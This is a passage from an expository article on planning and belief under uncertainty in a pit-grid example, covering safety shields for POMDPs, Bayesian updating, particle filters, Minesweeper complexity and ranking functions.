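The start isn't winning either. Before it moves, the agent can't rule out the layouts in which it will feel two breezes, so no policy brings out the gold with probability one. A shield built for this task would permit no action, even in [1,1].

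A more modest task is to climb out alive, with the gold as a bonus. Every position that the agent can reach by provably safe steps is then winning, because it can walk back the way it came. The shield always permits moves between visited squares and climbing out at [1,1]. Which new squares it permits depends on what the agent has felt:

| Felt so far | Pit layouts left | New squares permitted |
|---|---|---|
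| nothing in [1,1] | 8192 | [1,2], [2,1] |
| nothing in [1,1], breeze in [2,1] | 6144 | [1,2] |
| nothing in [1,1] or [1,2], breeze in [2,1] | 1024 | [1,3], [2,2] |
| nothing in [1,1], [1,2] or [2,1] | 1024 | [1,3], [2,2], [3,1] |
| nothing in [1,1], breezes in [1,2] and [2,1] | 5120 | none |

After sensing two breezes, an agent that has to get out leaves without the gold. This happens in 5120 of the 8192 layouts, though the count doesn't show how often it would happen in a real cave.

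This example is simple because the agent can go back. Suppose a hatch in [1,2] dropped the agent into [4,4], with no way back up. Even if the agent knew that [4,4] had no pit, it might feel a breeze there and have no provably safe way out. The shield would therefore block the hatch, although the drop itself is harmless.

### Conformant and contingent plans

AI planning researchers have long worked with sets of worlds. They call a plan conformant if it is a single sequence of actions that succeeds in every possible world, and contingent if it branches on what the agent observes. The father in Bolander's example, whose parcel is at one of two post offices, could follow a conformant plan by asking at the first office, asking at the second, and then going home. With a contingent plan, he would skip the second office if he already had the parcel.

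The difference is much larger in the pit grid. Suppose the agent has felt no breeze in [1,1] and must now commit to a fixed sequence of moves. It can safely visit [1,2] and [2,1], but each of the other 13 squares has a pit in some layout that is still possible, so no conformant plan can safely go further. A contingent plan can include a step such as "enter [2,2] if there is no breeze in [1,2]". In a cave without pits, an agent that plans this way never feels a breeze and can safely visit all 16 squares.

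Both kinds of plan can be described using supports. A conformant planner acts in a POMDP where every observation is the same, so its support changes only through its own actions. A winning policy corresponds to a strong cyclic plan, which is a contingent plan that may contain loops, such as "keep trying the ramp until you are at the top". A strong plan must reach the goal within a fixed number of steps, so the ramp plan is not strong.

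The plan is easier to find when the agent makes no observations. According to *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (2011), deciding whether such an agent can stay safe forever with probability one is PSPACE-complete. A computer can do this with memory that grows only polynomially with the number of states, though it may take very long. For an agent that does make observations, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that a computer can solve it in exponential time and that every method needs exponential time in the worst case.

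The pit grid is far from the worst case. The 8192 layouts left after the first observation have 2⁸¹⁹² subsets, a number with 2467 digits, but the agent can encounter only a tiny fraction of them. What it knows depends on which squares it has visited and where it felt a breeze. Each of the 15 squares other than the start is either unvisited, visited with a breeze or visited without one, so there are at most 3¹⁵ combinations, about 14 million.

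### Certainty and near-certainty

Zero risk is easier to handle than a little risk. According to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013), no algorithm can always determine whether some policy stays safe for ever with a probability of at least, say, 0.9. The supports are no longer enough to answer this question, and there are infinitely many beliefs to consider. Shields that accept a small risk therefore need other methods.

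Belly and colleagues prove that in a POMDP with finitely many states, if policies can bring the probability of staying safe arbitrarily close to one, some policy makes it exactly one. So when no policy is perfectly safe, the risk of every policy is at least some fixed positive amount.

The proof works by finding a minimum risk. Suppose there are $n$ states and no policy is perfectly safe. There are $2^n - 1$ possible supports. Whatever the agent does, some possible run must reach a hazard within that many steps, since otherwise the agent could keep returning to supports it had already been in and stay safe for ever. If $\beta$ is the smallest probability above zero in the model, that run has a probability of at least $\beta$ multiplied by itself once for each step. So every policy has

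$$P(\text{hazard}) \ge \beta^{\,2^n - 1}$$

and none can get closer to zero than that. The minimum can be absurdly low. With three states and $\beta = 0.1$ it is one in ten million, and with ten states it is far below any risk that anyone could measure. A planner that can tolerate such a risk gains little from the theorem, but one that insists on zero learns that no sequence of ever more careful policies will get it there if the support is not winning.

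When the task is to reach a goal, unlike when it is to stay safe, the agent may be able to bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to one even though no policy achieves one. Suppose a door's lock opens silently, with probability one half in each minute, and then stays open. The agent may pull the handle only once, and if the lock is still closed, it jams for good. If the agent waits $n$ minutes before pulling, it gets through with probability $1 - 1/2^n$. This approaches one as $n$ grows, but no policy reaches one, because an agent that waits forever never gets through. If the task were only to avoid jamming the lock, the agent could succeed with certainty by never pulling. For safety, the probability can come arbitrarily close to one only if some policy makes it equal to one. For reaching a goal, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the probability can come arbitrarily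 close to one.

The door also shows when probabilities become useful. The lock may be open or closed after one minute or after a hundred, so the agent's support is the same in both cases. Now suppose that the agent faces a series of such doors, where each failed pull incurs a penalty but lets it go on to the next door. Its goal is to get through infinitely many doors and fail only finitely often. Belly and colleagues analyse a POMDP with this structure. The agent can succeed with probability one by waiting one minute at the first door, two at the second, and so on, so that its chances of failing are ½, ¼, ⅛, .... These add up to a finite number, so with probability one the failures eventually stop. A policy based only on the support would treat every door alike and keep failing forever.

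An agent also needs probabilities if it has to minimize the expected cost of reaching its goal. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, looked for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that reach the goal with probability one. The set of possible transitions determines whether such a policy exists, but the expected cost depends on the probabilities. If every step has a positive cost, a computer can approximate the lowest expected cost, though the time needed may be double exponential in the size of the problem. If some steps can have a negative cost (a reward), no algorithm can do this in general. The agent in the pit grid can stay alive knowing only the support, but it needs the probabilities to collect its thousand points efficiently.

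### Shields in larger grids

In practice the main obstacle is the number of supports. Junges and colleagues tested their method on six kinds of grid task. In one, called Obstacle, an agent has to find the exit of a maze without stepping into a trap. Its starting position and the length of each step are uncertain, and it observes only whether it is in a trap or at the exit. A version with 65 states has about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports.

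They gave the whole graph of supports, in compressed form, to a standard verification program, which solved only 3 of 12 test problems within 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory. Their own method solved all 12, the slowest in under 13 minutes. It uses a solver to look for a simple policy that wins from some supports, then treats those supports as goals and looks for a simple policy that reaches them, and so on. Since every subset of a winning support is also winning, the program stores only the largest ones. The method can miss some winning supports, which would make the shield stricter than necessary but never unsafe. On these test problems, it found the largest winning region.

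Carr and colleagues then used these shields in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Without a shield, the agent has to fall into a trap, usually many times, to learn to avoid it. Carr and colleagues trained agents with five algorithms on the same six kinds of task. The table gives results for one algorithm, REINFORCE, over 5000 training episodes, averaged over the tasks. Each episode counts as at most one violation.

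| Training method | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3153 | 1023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield, then suddenly removed | 1867 | 502 |
| Shield, then gradually removed | 27 | 5 |

The theory predicts these zeros, because the map used to build the shield matched the simulated world exactly. They confirm that the program worked, but they are not evidence about worlds where the map is wrong. The experiment was more informative about learning. In most of the tasks the agent earns a reward only at the end, and an agent that keeps dying seldom gets that far. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but with it took about 47 steps and reached the exit. In Avoid, where the agent has to get past patrolling robots, the unshielded learner learned to hide in a corner, with an average score of −100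 when the best possible was 991.

Giving some agents their current support as an extra input helped them learn faster, but they still made unsafe moves without the shield. The support records where the agent may be now but not where each action may lead, which the shield also takes into account.

However, the shield's guarantee that an agent will eventually reach its goal doesn't limit how many steps it takes. In Evade, the agent must reach a door while a faster robot roams the grid. Moving at random, the agent reached the door about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it. The experiment ended each episode after a fixed number of steps, so even a shielded agent could run out of time.

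Later work divided the grid to make larger problems manageable. Sheng and colleagues computed a winning region for each of the four rooms in their example, starting with the room that contained the goal and working back. They combined the shields with a planner that represents its belief by a random sample of states. They acknowledge that this creates a new risk, because the sample may omit an unlikely state. If the agent is actually in that state, the shield has checked the wrong support. The guarantee depends on keeping every possible state, including those a planner would normally ignore as improbable.

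Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, extended the approach and proved that the combined shield keeps the agent away from hazards. Each part of the model includes the states just beyond its border, so its shield can block exits that lead straight into a hazard. The agent may take an action only if the shields of all the parts permit it. For an Obstacle grid with 401 states, Carr and colleagues stopped trying to compute a single shield after 100,000 seconds, while computing the shields for the parts took 1605 seconds.

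They report that manageable size increased by two orders of magnitude, but their state counts suggest a smaller gain. In a task called Intercept, for example, the largest grid for which they could compute a single shield had 9,690 states, and the largest for partial shields had 49,235. While learning, agents with partial shields succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both succeeded in 95%. Neither kind of agent ever reached a hazard. The violation counts for agents without a shield were probably not measured again, because they are identical to those from 2022 even though the earlier experiment averaged over six tasks and this one used four.

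Computing larger shields does not make them less strict. In the 2022 experiments on Evade, the shield blocked some moves that were very unlikely to lead to a collision. Unshielded agents took those moves, rarely collided, and earned almost as much reward on average as shielded agents.

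## Estimating how likely a hazard is

An agent willing to run small risks needs the hazard probability of each action. To calculate it, the agent needs a prior, which gives each layout a probability before any observations. In the textbook's prior for the pit grid, which Chiarandini reproduces, each square except the start has a pit with probability 0.2, independently of the other squares. The calculation is the same for any probability $p$.

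### The five worlds with probabilities

A square has a pit with probability $p$ and is clear with probability $1-p$, so the prior probability of each world is a product of three factors, one for each of the squares [1,3], [2,2] and [3,1].

| World | Pits | Prior probability | With $p = 0.2$ | After both breezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [2,2] | $p(1-p)^2$ | 0.128 | 0.552 |
| B | [1,3], [2,2] | $p^2(1-p)$ | 0.032 | 0.138 |
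| C | [2,2], [3,1] | $p^2(1-p)$ | 0.032 | 0.138 |
| D | [1,3], [3,1] | $p^2(1-p)$ | 0.032 | 0.138 |
| E | all three | $p^3$ | 0.008 | 0.034 |

The breezes leave only these five worlds, whose prior probabilities add up to

$$p(1-p)^2 + 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = p\,[1 + p(1-p)]$$

The agent divides each prior probability by this total so that they add up to one again, which gives the last column. Square [2,2] has a pit in A, B, C and E, whose prior probabilities add up to exactly $p$. Square [1,3] has one in B, D and E, which add up to $p^2(2-p)$, and [3,1] is its mirror image. Dividing by the total gives

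$$P(\text{pit in }[2,2]) = \frac{1}{1+p(1-p)} \qquad P(\text{pit in }[1,3]) = \frac{p(2-p)}{1+p(1-p)}$$

| Prior $p$ | Hazard probability of [2,2] | Hazard probability of [1,3] and of [3,1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Square [2,2] is the most dangerous because a single pit there would explain both breezes, whereas if [2,2] has no pit, there must be two pits elsewhere. The rarer pits are, the less likely it is that there are two. With $p = 0.5$, all five worlds are equally probable, so counting them gives the same result.

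An exercise in *13. Quantifying Uncertainity*, a problem set for the textbook's chapter on probability, uses the prior of 0.01 to compare a logical agent with a probabilistic one when both have to enter one of the three squares. The logical agent knows only that each square may have a pit, and if it picks at random it dies 34% of the time. The probabilistic agent enters [1,3] or [3,1] and dies 2% of the time.

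### The order of the squares and the size of the risk

The hazard probabilities change a good deal from row to row, but [2,2] is always the worst square. This holds for every prior that gives the three squares equal chances of a pit. Let $b$ stand for the two breezes, and let all the probabilities take into account that the visited squares are clear. Then

$$P([2,2] \mid b) = \frac{P([2,2])}{P(b)} = \frac{P([1,3])}{P(b)} \ge \frac{P([1,3] \text{ and } b)}{P(b)} = P([1,3] \mid b)$$

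where [2,2] is short for "a pit in [2,2]". The first step holds because a pit in [2,2] always causes both breezes, and the second because the two squares have equal priors. The proof doesn't require the pits to be independent of one another. In another exercise from the same set, exactly one fifth of the squares other than the start have pits, which means 3 of the 15. Finding a pit in one square then makes pits elsewhere less likely. Of the layouts with three pits that fit the agent's observations, 45 belong to world A, 10 each to B, C and D, and 1 to E. Square [2,2] has a pit in 66 of these 76 layouts and [1,3] in 21, so the hazard probabilities are 0.87 and 0.28.

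An agent therefore doesn't need to know $p$ to choose among the three squares, but it needs at least a rough value to decide whether to enter any of them. With the earlier scores of 1000 points for surviving the step, −1000 for dying and 0 for leaving, entering [1,3] scores an average of about 380 points if $p = 0.2$ and −200 if $p = 0.5$. The agent should enter if $p$ is below about 0.38 and leave if it is above.

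An average value of $p$ can also mislead. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of cave, and squares have pits with probability 0.01 in one kind and 0.39 in the other. The average is 0.2, so an agent might estimate a 0.31 probability of a pit in [1,3]. But two breezes in the first three squares are strong evidence that the cave is the dangerous kind. Taking this into account raises the probability of a pit in [1,3] to 0.48, and the probability for [2,2] is 0.82.

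The ranking of the squares by risk can change if their priors differ. Suppose the agent knows that [2,2] lies on solid rock, where the probability of a pit is 0.01, and that [1,3] and [3,1] lie on crumbling ground, where it is 0.5. World D, which has pits in [1,3] and [3,1], then has a prior probability of 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2475, and each of the other four worlds has 0.0025. Given the breezes, the hazard probability is about 0.04 for [2,2] and 0.98 for each of the other two squares. Even if [1,3] and [3,1] have the usual prior of 0.2, [2,2] becomes the safest square once its own prior falls below 1/21, or about 0.048.

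### Updating the belief

Suppose the agent with $p = 0.2$ enters [1,3] and survives. This rules out worlds B, D and E. A and C remain, with probabilities in the ratio 0.128 to 0.032, so A now has probability 0.8 and C has 0.2. The agent now knows that [2,2] has a pit, because nothing else can explain the breeze in [1,2]. That pit also explains the breeze in [2,1], so the probability of a pit in [3,1] falls from 0.31 back to the prior of 0.2.

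This was an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each world by the probability of the observation in that world and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rule is especially simple here because each observation is either certain or impossible in each world. In general, the agent's actions can also change the state, and its sensors can make mistakes. If the agent has belief $\beta$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$, its new belief is

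$$\beta'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} \beta(s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_{s''} P(o \mid s'') \sum_{s} \beta(s)\,P(s'' \mid s, a)}$$

The sum over $s$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after the action, and the factor $P(o \mid s')$ adjusts that probability for the observation. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) includes a version in which the state determines the observation, so this factor is always 0 or 1.

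The prediction can change the belief even if the agent observes nothing. *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994) describes a robot trying to pick up a block. Its gripper is dry with probability 0.7. A dry gripper succeeds 95% of the time and a wet one 50%, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.815. It can first run a drying routine that works 80% of the time. This raises the probability of a dry gripper to 0.94 and of a successful grasp to 0.923, although the robot never checks whether the gripper is dry.

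Noisy sensors increase the difference between a belief and a set of possible worlds. Suppose the breeze sensor is right 90% of the time and reports a breeze in both [1,2] and [2,1]. Neither report rules out any world, so all eight arrangements of pits in the three squares remain possible. But with $p = 0.2$, the reports raise the hazard probability of [2,2] from 0.2 to 0.75 and that of [1,3] from 0.2 to 0.32.

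Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, give a similar example with measurements. A sensor reports a distance with an error of at most 2, and all its readings lie between 2.8 and 3.1, so the agent can be certain only that the distance is between 1.1 and 4.8. Further readings of 3 would never narrow that range, but each one should increase the agent's degree of belief that the distance is close to 3. In their system, each possible world has a weight, and the agent multiplies it by the likelihood of what happened in that world.

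Bacchus and colleagues warn against a common mistake in applying Bayes' rule. A room may or may not contain a book, and its light may be on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. A robot's camera can detect the book only if the light is on, so if it detects the book, the light must be on. But an agent that updates on the book being in the room, instead of on having detected it, would still put the probability that the light is on at one half. An agent therefore needs to model when its sensors work, as well as the world itself.

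### Larger grids

Calculating the probability of a pit in [1,3] directly means summing over every arrangement of pits in the other 12 unvisited squares, once with a pit in [1,3] and once without, which takes 8192 terms. *Details of the wumpus world calculations* gives a shorter calculation with only eight terms, four for each case. The resulting weights are 0.072 for a pit and 0.16 for no pit, so the probability of a pit is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.16), or about 0.31.

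*The Wumpus World* (2020), a companion handout, proves that the two calculations agree. The breezes depend only on the squares next to visited ones, which the handout calls the frontier. Because the pits are independent, the probability of a layout is the probability of its frontier multiplied by the probability of the squares beyond it. For each frontier, the probabilities of all possible arrangements beyond it add up to one, so those squares don't affect the result. They do affect it if the agent knows the total number of pits. With exactly three pits, world A has 45 layouts because there are 45 ways to place the other two pits among the ten squares beyond the frontier.

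The frontier also grows as the agent explores, but it often splits into groups that can be handled separately. Programs that play the computer game Minesweeper use this separation. The player uncovers squares, some of which hide mines, and each clear square shows how many of its neighbours (up to eight) have mines. *A Minesweeper Solver Using Logic Inference, CSP and Sampling* (2018) describes a program that divides the covered squares into groups with no clues in common. Checking every arrangement of a group of $n$ squares takes about $2^n$ steps. Most groups have fewer than 25 squares, and the program examines a random sample of at most 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) arrangements per group, which takes about five seconds. It then uses the total number of mines to rule out some combinations.

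Other methods shorten the calculation within a group. A clue of 2 with eight covered neighbours means that exactly two of them have mines, and a full table for this clue has 2⁸ = 256 entries. Vomlel and Tichavsky (2014) approximate such a table by a sum of products, each with one factor per square. The approximation needs three products for this clue, whereas an exact sum needs eight.

No method is likely to be fast on every board. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games and puzzles, reports that deciding whether any arrangement of mines fits the clues is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. *Minesweeper with Limited Moves* treats all arrangements that fit the clues as equally likely, and considers whether a player who can't uncover any more squares can correctly name the positions of all the mines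 with at least a given probability. The player's best chance is one divided by the number of arrangements, so answering means counting them, and the problem is complete for PP, a class of counting problems at least as hard as NP.

How often a Minesweeper player has to guess depends on how common mines are. Louf (2025), in *Phase transition for Minesweeper*, studied boards of $n$ squares as $n$ grows, where each square has a mine independently with probability $p$. If $p$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/6}$, a program that uncovers only provably safe squares after its opening moves clears the board with probability approaching one. If $p$ shrinks more slowly, every program fails with probability approaching one. The critical density therefore halves when the number of squares is multiplied by 64.

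Away from the edges of the board, the smallest position that forces a guess has six mines, though three can be enough in a corner. The clues in the six-mine position leave a covered two-by-two block with one mine in each row and column, so the mines lie on one diagonal or the other. Both arrangements have the same number of mines, so they are equally likely whatever $p$ is. Even a player who knows every probability exactly has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and at best a chance of about $2^{-k}$ of winning on a board with $k$ such blocks.

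### Sampling worlds

When there are too many worlds to list, an agent can draw a random sample of them and count how many have a pit in a given square. In the pit grid with $p = 0.2$, it could generate 10,000 random layouts and discard those that don't match what it felt. About 1500 would remain, and about 31% of those would have a pit in [1,3]. This estimate of the pit's probability would typically be off by about one percentage point.

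Sampling does worse when hazards are rare. With $p = 0.01$, only about 100 of the 10,000 layouts would match, and on average two of those would have a pit in [1,3]. About one time in seven, none would, and the agent would conclude that [1,3] was certain to be safe. A shield can make the same mistake when it checks a sample of states instead of the full support.

If the agent's state changes as it moves, it can update the sample instead of starting again. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes the standard method, the particle filter. Each particle is one state the agent may be in, and each update has three steps:

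1. Simulate the agent's action from every particle, with random effects drawn from the model.
2. Give each resulting particle a weight according to how well it predicts the actual observation.
3. Draw a new sample from the particles, with heavier ones more likely to be drawn and some drawn more than once.

POMCP, a widely used planning program for POMDPs, uses a simpler method. It simulates the action from randomly chosen particles and keeps only the results whose simulated observation equals the real one. The main advantage, according to *POrTAL* (2025), is that the planner needs only a simulator, not an explicit table of probabilities. However, *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) points out that when the observations are camera images, a simulated image almost never matches the real one exactly. Its method instead uses a separate perception model to estimate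 how likely the image is in each simulated state.

Step 3 introduces a problem that *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) calls impoverishment. Drawing from the existing particles never adds a new state, so after many updates the sample may consist of copies of a few states. If the layouts with a pit in [1,3] drop out, no later observation can bring them back. The paper's remedy is to compress the sample into a list of numbers and have a neural network generate new particles from it at each update. This can also fail permanently if a single update loses most of the states that are still possible.

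### Pollock's objection

Drawing more samples doesn't correct a wrong prior. A million layouts drawn with $p = 0.2$ give a very precise answer, but it is wrong if the true probability of a pit is not 0.2. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026), which analyses an agent that learns its model while acting, therefore separates the error in the model's estimates from the error due to using finitely many particles.

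The philosopher John Pollock argued in *The Need for an Epistemology* that a realistic agent can't have a complete probability distribution. He imagined a rover on Mars whose solar panels and radio have failed. It must get back to its lander before dark, over unfamiliar ground where some of the sand is soft enough to trap it, and an approaching sandstorm may make the lander move. Many of the probabilities the rover has to weigh concern things its designers could not have known before the mission.

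Part of his argument is about storage. If 300 yes-or-no variables may matter, a complete distribution has to assign a probability to each of 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Even a very crude camera, with 10 by 10 pixels in three colours, has 300 variables.

The usual reply is that an agent can generate the distribution from a few numbers instead of storing it. A table for the 15 squares of the pit grid would have 32,768 entries, but because pits occur independently, the agent can compute every entry from the single number $p$. When variables are not fully independent, researchers use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences and a small table of probabilities for each variable. Pollock answered that this helps only if the variables have few connections. Even if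 a network recorded only one in every trillion of the 10⁹⁰ probabilities, it would contain 10⁷⁸ of them.

Pollock's main example is a puzzle about 300 blocks on a table, half of them greasy. A robot arm removes a dry block every time and a greasy one 10% of the time. Each attempt costs two dollars, each block removed earns a hundred, and the player has 300 turns. Between turns, the player can pay a dollar to see which blocks are left. People see at once that they should try each block once and never look. Pollock argued that no Bayesian network of practical size can represent the puzzle. He thought the arrows would form a loop, which such networks don't allow, because greasiness affects whether a block stays on the table, and seeing it there affects the probability that it is greasy.

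The network needs an arrow in only one direction, from greasiness to staying. The agent reasons in the other direction with Bayes' rule, just as it infers a pit from a breeze although the pit causes the breeze. The network can also represent the fact that exactly 150 blocks are greasy. It does this with a running count of greasy blocks, taken in order, since the probability that the next block is greasy depends only on that count. This takes fewer than 50,000 numbers.

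Planning can still be hard when the belief is compact. In *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, Pollock calculated that a player in this puzzle could arrive at more than 10⁷⁴⁴ different beliefs, so no planner can compute the best action for each one. He acknowledged that there might be a way to split the problem into manageable parts, but thought that existing methods would not find it.

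### Where the numbers come from

The other part of Pollock's argument is harder to answer. An agent in new surroundings doesn't know which variables matter, let alone their probabilities. Pollock called this limited knowledge "thin". He also thought that letting the agent choose its own degrees of belief wouldn't help, because the laws of probability allow almost any choice, including ones unrelated to how the world is.

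His own solution was to estimate probabilities from frequencies. A rover that has found 95% of reddish patches of sand to be soft concludes that reddish sand in general is soft with a probability of about 0.95. It then applies this figure to the patch in front of it. If it also knows that reddish sand of a certain texture is soft only 60% of the time, and the patch has that texture, it uses the narrower figure instead. The rover gives up such conclusions when it learns something more specific about the patch.

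The agent in the pit grid could do the same with records from other caves. Suppose it has seen 20 squares there and 4 had pits. Its estimate of $p$ is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.09. For values of $p$ from 0.11 to 0.29, the hazard probability of [1,3] runs from 0.19 to 0.41. That range is wide, but with the scores used earlier, the agent should enter [1,3] at any probability within it. Comparing only similar squares, for example those with the same kind of rock, would be more relevant, but the agent has seen fewer of them. Ten yes-or-no features divide the squares into 1024 kinds, and a rover would never have sampled most of them.

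More recent systems learn a whole model in this way. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses a language model's general knowledge to make up for some of the missing data. A particle filter measures how well each candidate model fits recorded actions and observations. The agent then uses the same filter to track its belief while planning. The filter adds new particles when too few existing particles fit an observation.

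An agent may not need a full model, though, if its tasks are limited. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves that an agent that acts optimally for a sufficiently wide range of goals must know the transition probabilities, even if it can't see the state. The proof depends on goals that refer to the hidden states. An agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can act optimally without knowing the underlying world.

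An agent that knows only some of the probabilities can settle some decisions in the pit grid but not others. Suppose it knows that each of the three squares has a prior probability of 0.2, but not whether pits tend to occur together. By the earlier proof, [2,2] is still at least as dangerous as [1,3] and has a hazard probability of at least one half. But the hazard probability of [1,3] could be anything from 0 to 1. If pits never occur close together, world A is the only one left and [1,3] is safe. If they occur only along cracks in the rock that run diagonally through all three squares, [1,3] is certain to have a pit. The agent could record this range instead of a single number, but it would be no more useful than the set of worlds for deciding whether to enter [1,3].

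## Ranking worlds without numbers

An agent may know that pits are rare without knowing how rare. It can then order the possible worlds from most to least plausible instead of assigning them probabilities. Philosophers and computer scientists developed several versions of this idea, mostly between the late 1980s and the early 2000s.

### Degrees of surprise

In *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2013) looks for a formal account of plain belief, that is, of taking something to be true. He regards probability theory as the best available account of learning from experience, but finds nothing in it that corresponds to plain belief.

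His ranking functions give each world a whole number. Worlds that would not surprise the agent have rank 0, worlds that would surprise it have rank 1, more surprising ones rank 2, and so on, with ∞ for the impossible. At least one world must have rank 0. *Arguing for Decisions* (2013), which uses the ranks in a model of decision making, gives the two rules for calculating with them:

$$\kappa(p) = \min_{w \,\models\, p} \kappa(w) \qquad \kappa(p \mid q) = \kappa(p \wedge q) - \kappa(q)$$

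A statement $p$ has the same rank as the least surprising world in which it is true. When an agent learns $q$, it keeps only the worlds in which $q$ is true and subtracts the rank of $q$ from each of their ranks, so that the lowest is 0 again. The agent believes $p$ if the opposite of $p$ has a rank above 0.

Suppose that in the pit grid each pit costs one degree of surprise.

| World | Pits | Rank before the breezes | Rank after both breezes |
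|---|---|---|---|
| A | [2,2] | 1 | 0 |
| B | [1,3], [2,2] | 2 | 1 |
| C | [2,2], [3,1] | 2 | 1 |
| D | [1,3], [3,1] | 2 | 1 |
| E | all three | 3 | 2 |

The agent now expects world A. It believes that [2,2] has a pit, because the only world without one is D, at rank 1. A pit in [1,3] would surprise it by one degree, so it believes that [1,3] is clear. [1,3] is still possibly unsafe, but the agent treats it as safe by default, until it learns otherwise. So the ranking separates [1,3] from [2,2], which no rule covered by the Arrow and Hurwicz theorem could do, and it needs no value for $p$.

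Whether this is a good summary still depends on $p$. A rank keeps only the power of $p$ in a probability. When $p$ is small, the hazard probability of [1,3] is about $2p$, so its rank is 1. If $p = 0.01$, the hazard probability is 0.02 and "safe by default" is a fair description. If $p = 0.2$, it is 0.31, and few people would call that safe. Above $p \approx 0.23$, even the expected world has a probability below 0.5.

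The squares can also differ in rank. If [2,2] lies on solid rock, where a pit adds three degrees of surprise, A starts at rank 3 and D at rank 2. The agent then expects D and treats [2,2] as safe by default. To conclude this, it needs to know that one pit in the rock is more surprising than two pits elsewhere, which doesn't follow from an ordering of the squares alone.

Spohn, in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, sets ranks beside older models of uncertainty without probabilities, such as Shackle's functions of potential surprise. He counts it among their virtues that they come with a full account of how an agent should revise them. Bonet and Pearl (2013), in *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs*, write this revision in the same form as the Bayesian update for POMDPs. If the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the new rank of state $s'$ is

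$$\kappa'(s') = \min_{s}\,[\kappa(s) + \kappa(s' \mid s, a)] + \kappa(o \mid s') - c$$

where $c$ is the number that brings the lowest rank back to 0. Sums have replaced the products in Bayes' rule, and a minimum has replaced the sum.

For example, suppose that the breeze sensor can be wrong and that each error adds one degree. After two reports of a breeze, world A has one pit and involves no errors, for a total of 1. A grid with none of the three pits involves two errors, and a grid with a pit only in [1,3] has one pit and involves one error, so both total 2. The agent subtracts 1 and again expects A. The method is less sensitive to weaker evidence. If the agent enters [1,3] and survives, the probability of a pit in [3,1] falls from 0.31 to 0.2 when $p = 0.2$, but the pit's rank stays at 1.

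### Possibility measures and plausibility orders

A possibility measure gives each world a level between 0 and 1, with at least one world at 1, and gives an event the level of its most possible world. The necessity of an event is one minus the possibility of its opposite. According to *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions* (2013), Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who developed much of the theory, observed that a rank is the negative logarithm of a possibility. With base-10 logarithms, the possibilities 1, 0.1 and 0.01 become ranks 0, 1 and 2, and multiplying possibilities is the same as adding ranks.

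Many users of possibility measures, however, want only the order of the levels to matter. Multiplying levels then makes no sense, so they give a combination of independent events the level of its least possible part. In the pit grid, if a pit has possibility 0.1, a layout with one pit has level 0.1, and so does a layout with three. The five worlds tie, and the agent again has only a plain set of worlds. To make A the favourite, someone has to specify directly that layouts with more pits are less possible.

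*Don't Plan for the Unexpected* (Andersen, Bolander and Jensen, 2013) uses a plausibility order, which arranges the worlds from most to least plausible, with ties allowed, but assigns them no levels. The agent believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible worlds. When it acts, it compares the resulting worlds first by how plausible the action's latest effect is, and uses the earlier order only to break ties. One new surprise therefore outweighs any number of old ones, whereas with ranks, new and old surprises of the same degree count equally.

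### Planning for what the agent expects

Andersen and colleagues use plausibility orders to choose plans. In their main example, an agent at the top of dark stairs wants to reach the basement unharmed. There is a light switch beside it. The agent believes, but does not know, that the bulb works. If it walks down in the dark, it will probably trip.

No strong plan exists here, because the bulb may be broken. A weak plan needs only one possible outcome that reaches the goal, so walking down in the dark counts as one. The sensible plan is to flick the switch and then walk down, but neither category singles it out. Andersen and colleagues call this a strong plausibility plan because it reaches the goal as long as each action has one of its most plausible outcomes.

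Their algorithm searches a tree of actions and outcomes, and they prove that it always stops and finds a plan of the requested kind if one exists. A search for a strong plausibility plan never has to examine more of the tree than a search for a strong plan, because it can skip the surprising outcomes. If the light fails to come on, the agent can make a new plan from there, such as replacing the bulb.

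Replanning works in the basement because the agent finds out about the bulb before it steps onto the stairs. In the pit grid, the agent finds out about a pit by falling into it. If we assume, as before, that an agent that survives its next step will get the gold, then entering [1,3] begins a strong plausibility plan, and the search never examines the outcome in which the agent dies. An agent can safely leave surprises out of its plans only if it can recover from them.

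Bonet and Pearl instead keep the surprising outcomes and give them very small weights. They first point out why planning with bare ranks fails. In the rank version of the standard planning equation, every state except the goal usually has the same cost, because adding costs of the same order gives a cost of that order. The agent then has no basis for choosing between actions. To avoid this, Bonet and Pearl translate ranks into powers of a very small unknown number $\varepsilon$, and split the weight of each rank equally among its worlds. For the stuck position this gives:

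- World A: $1 - \varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$
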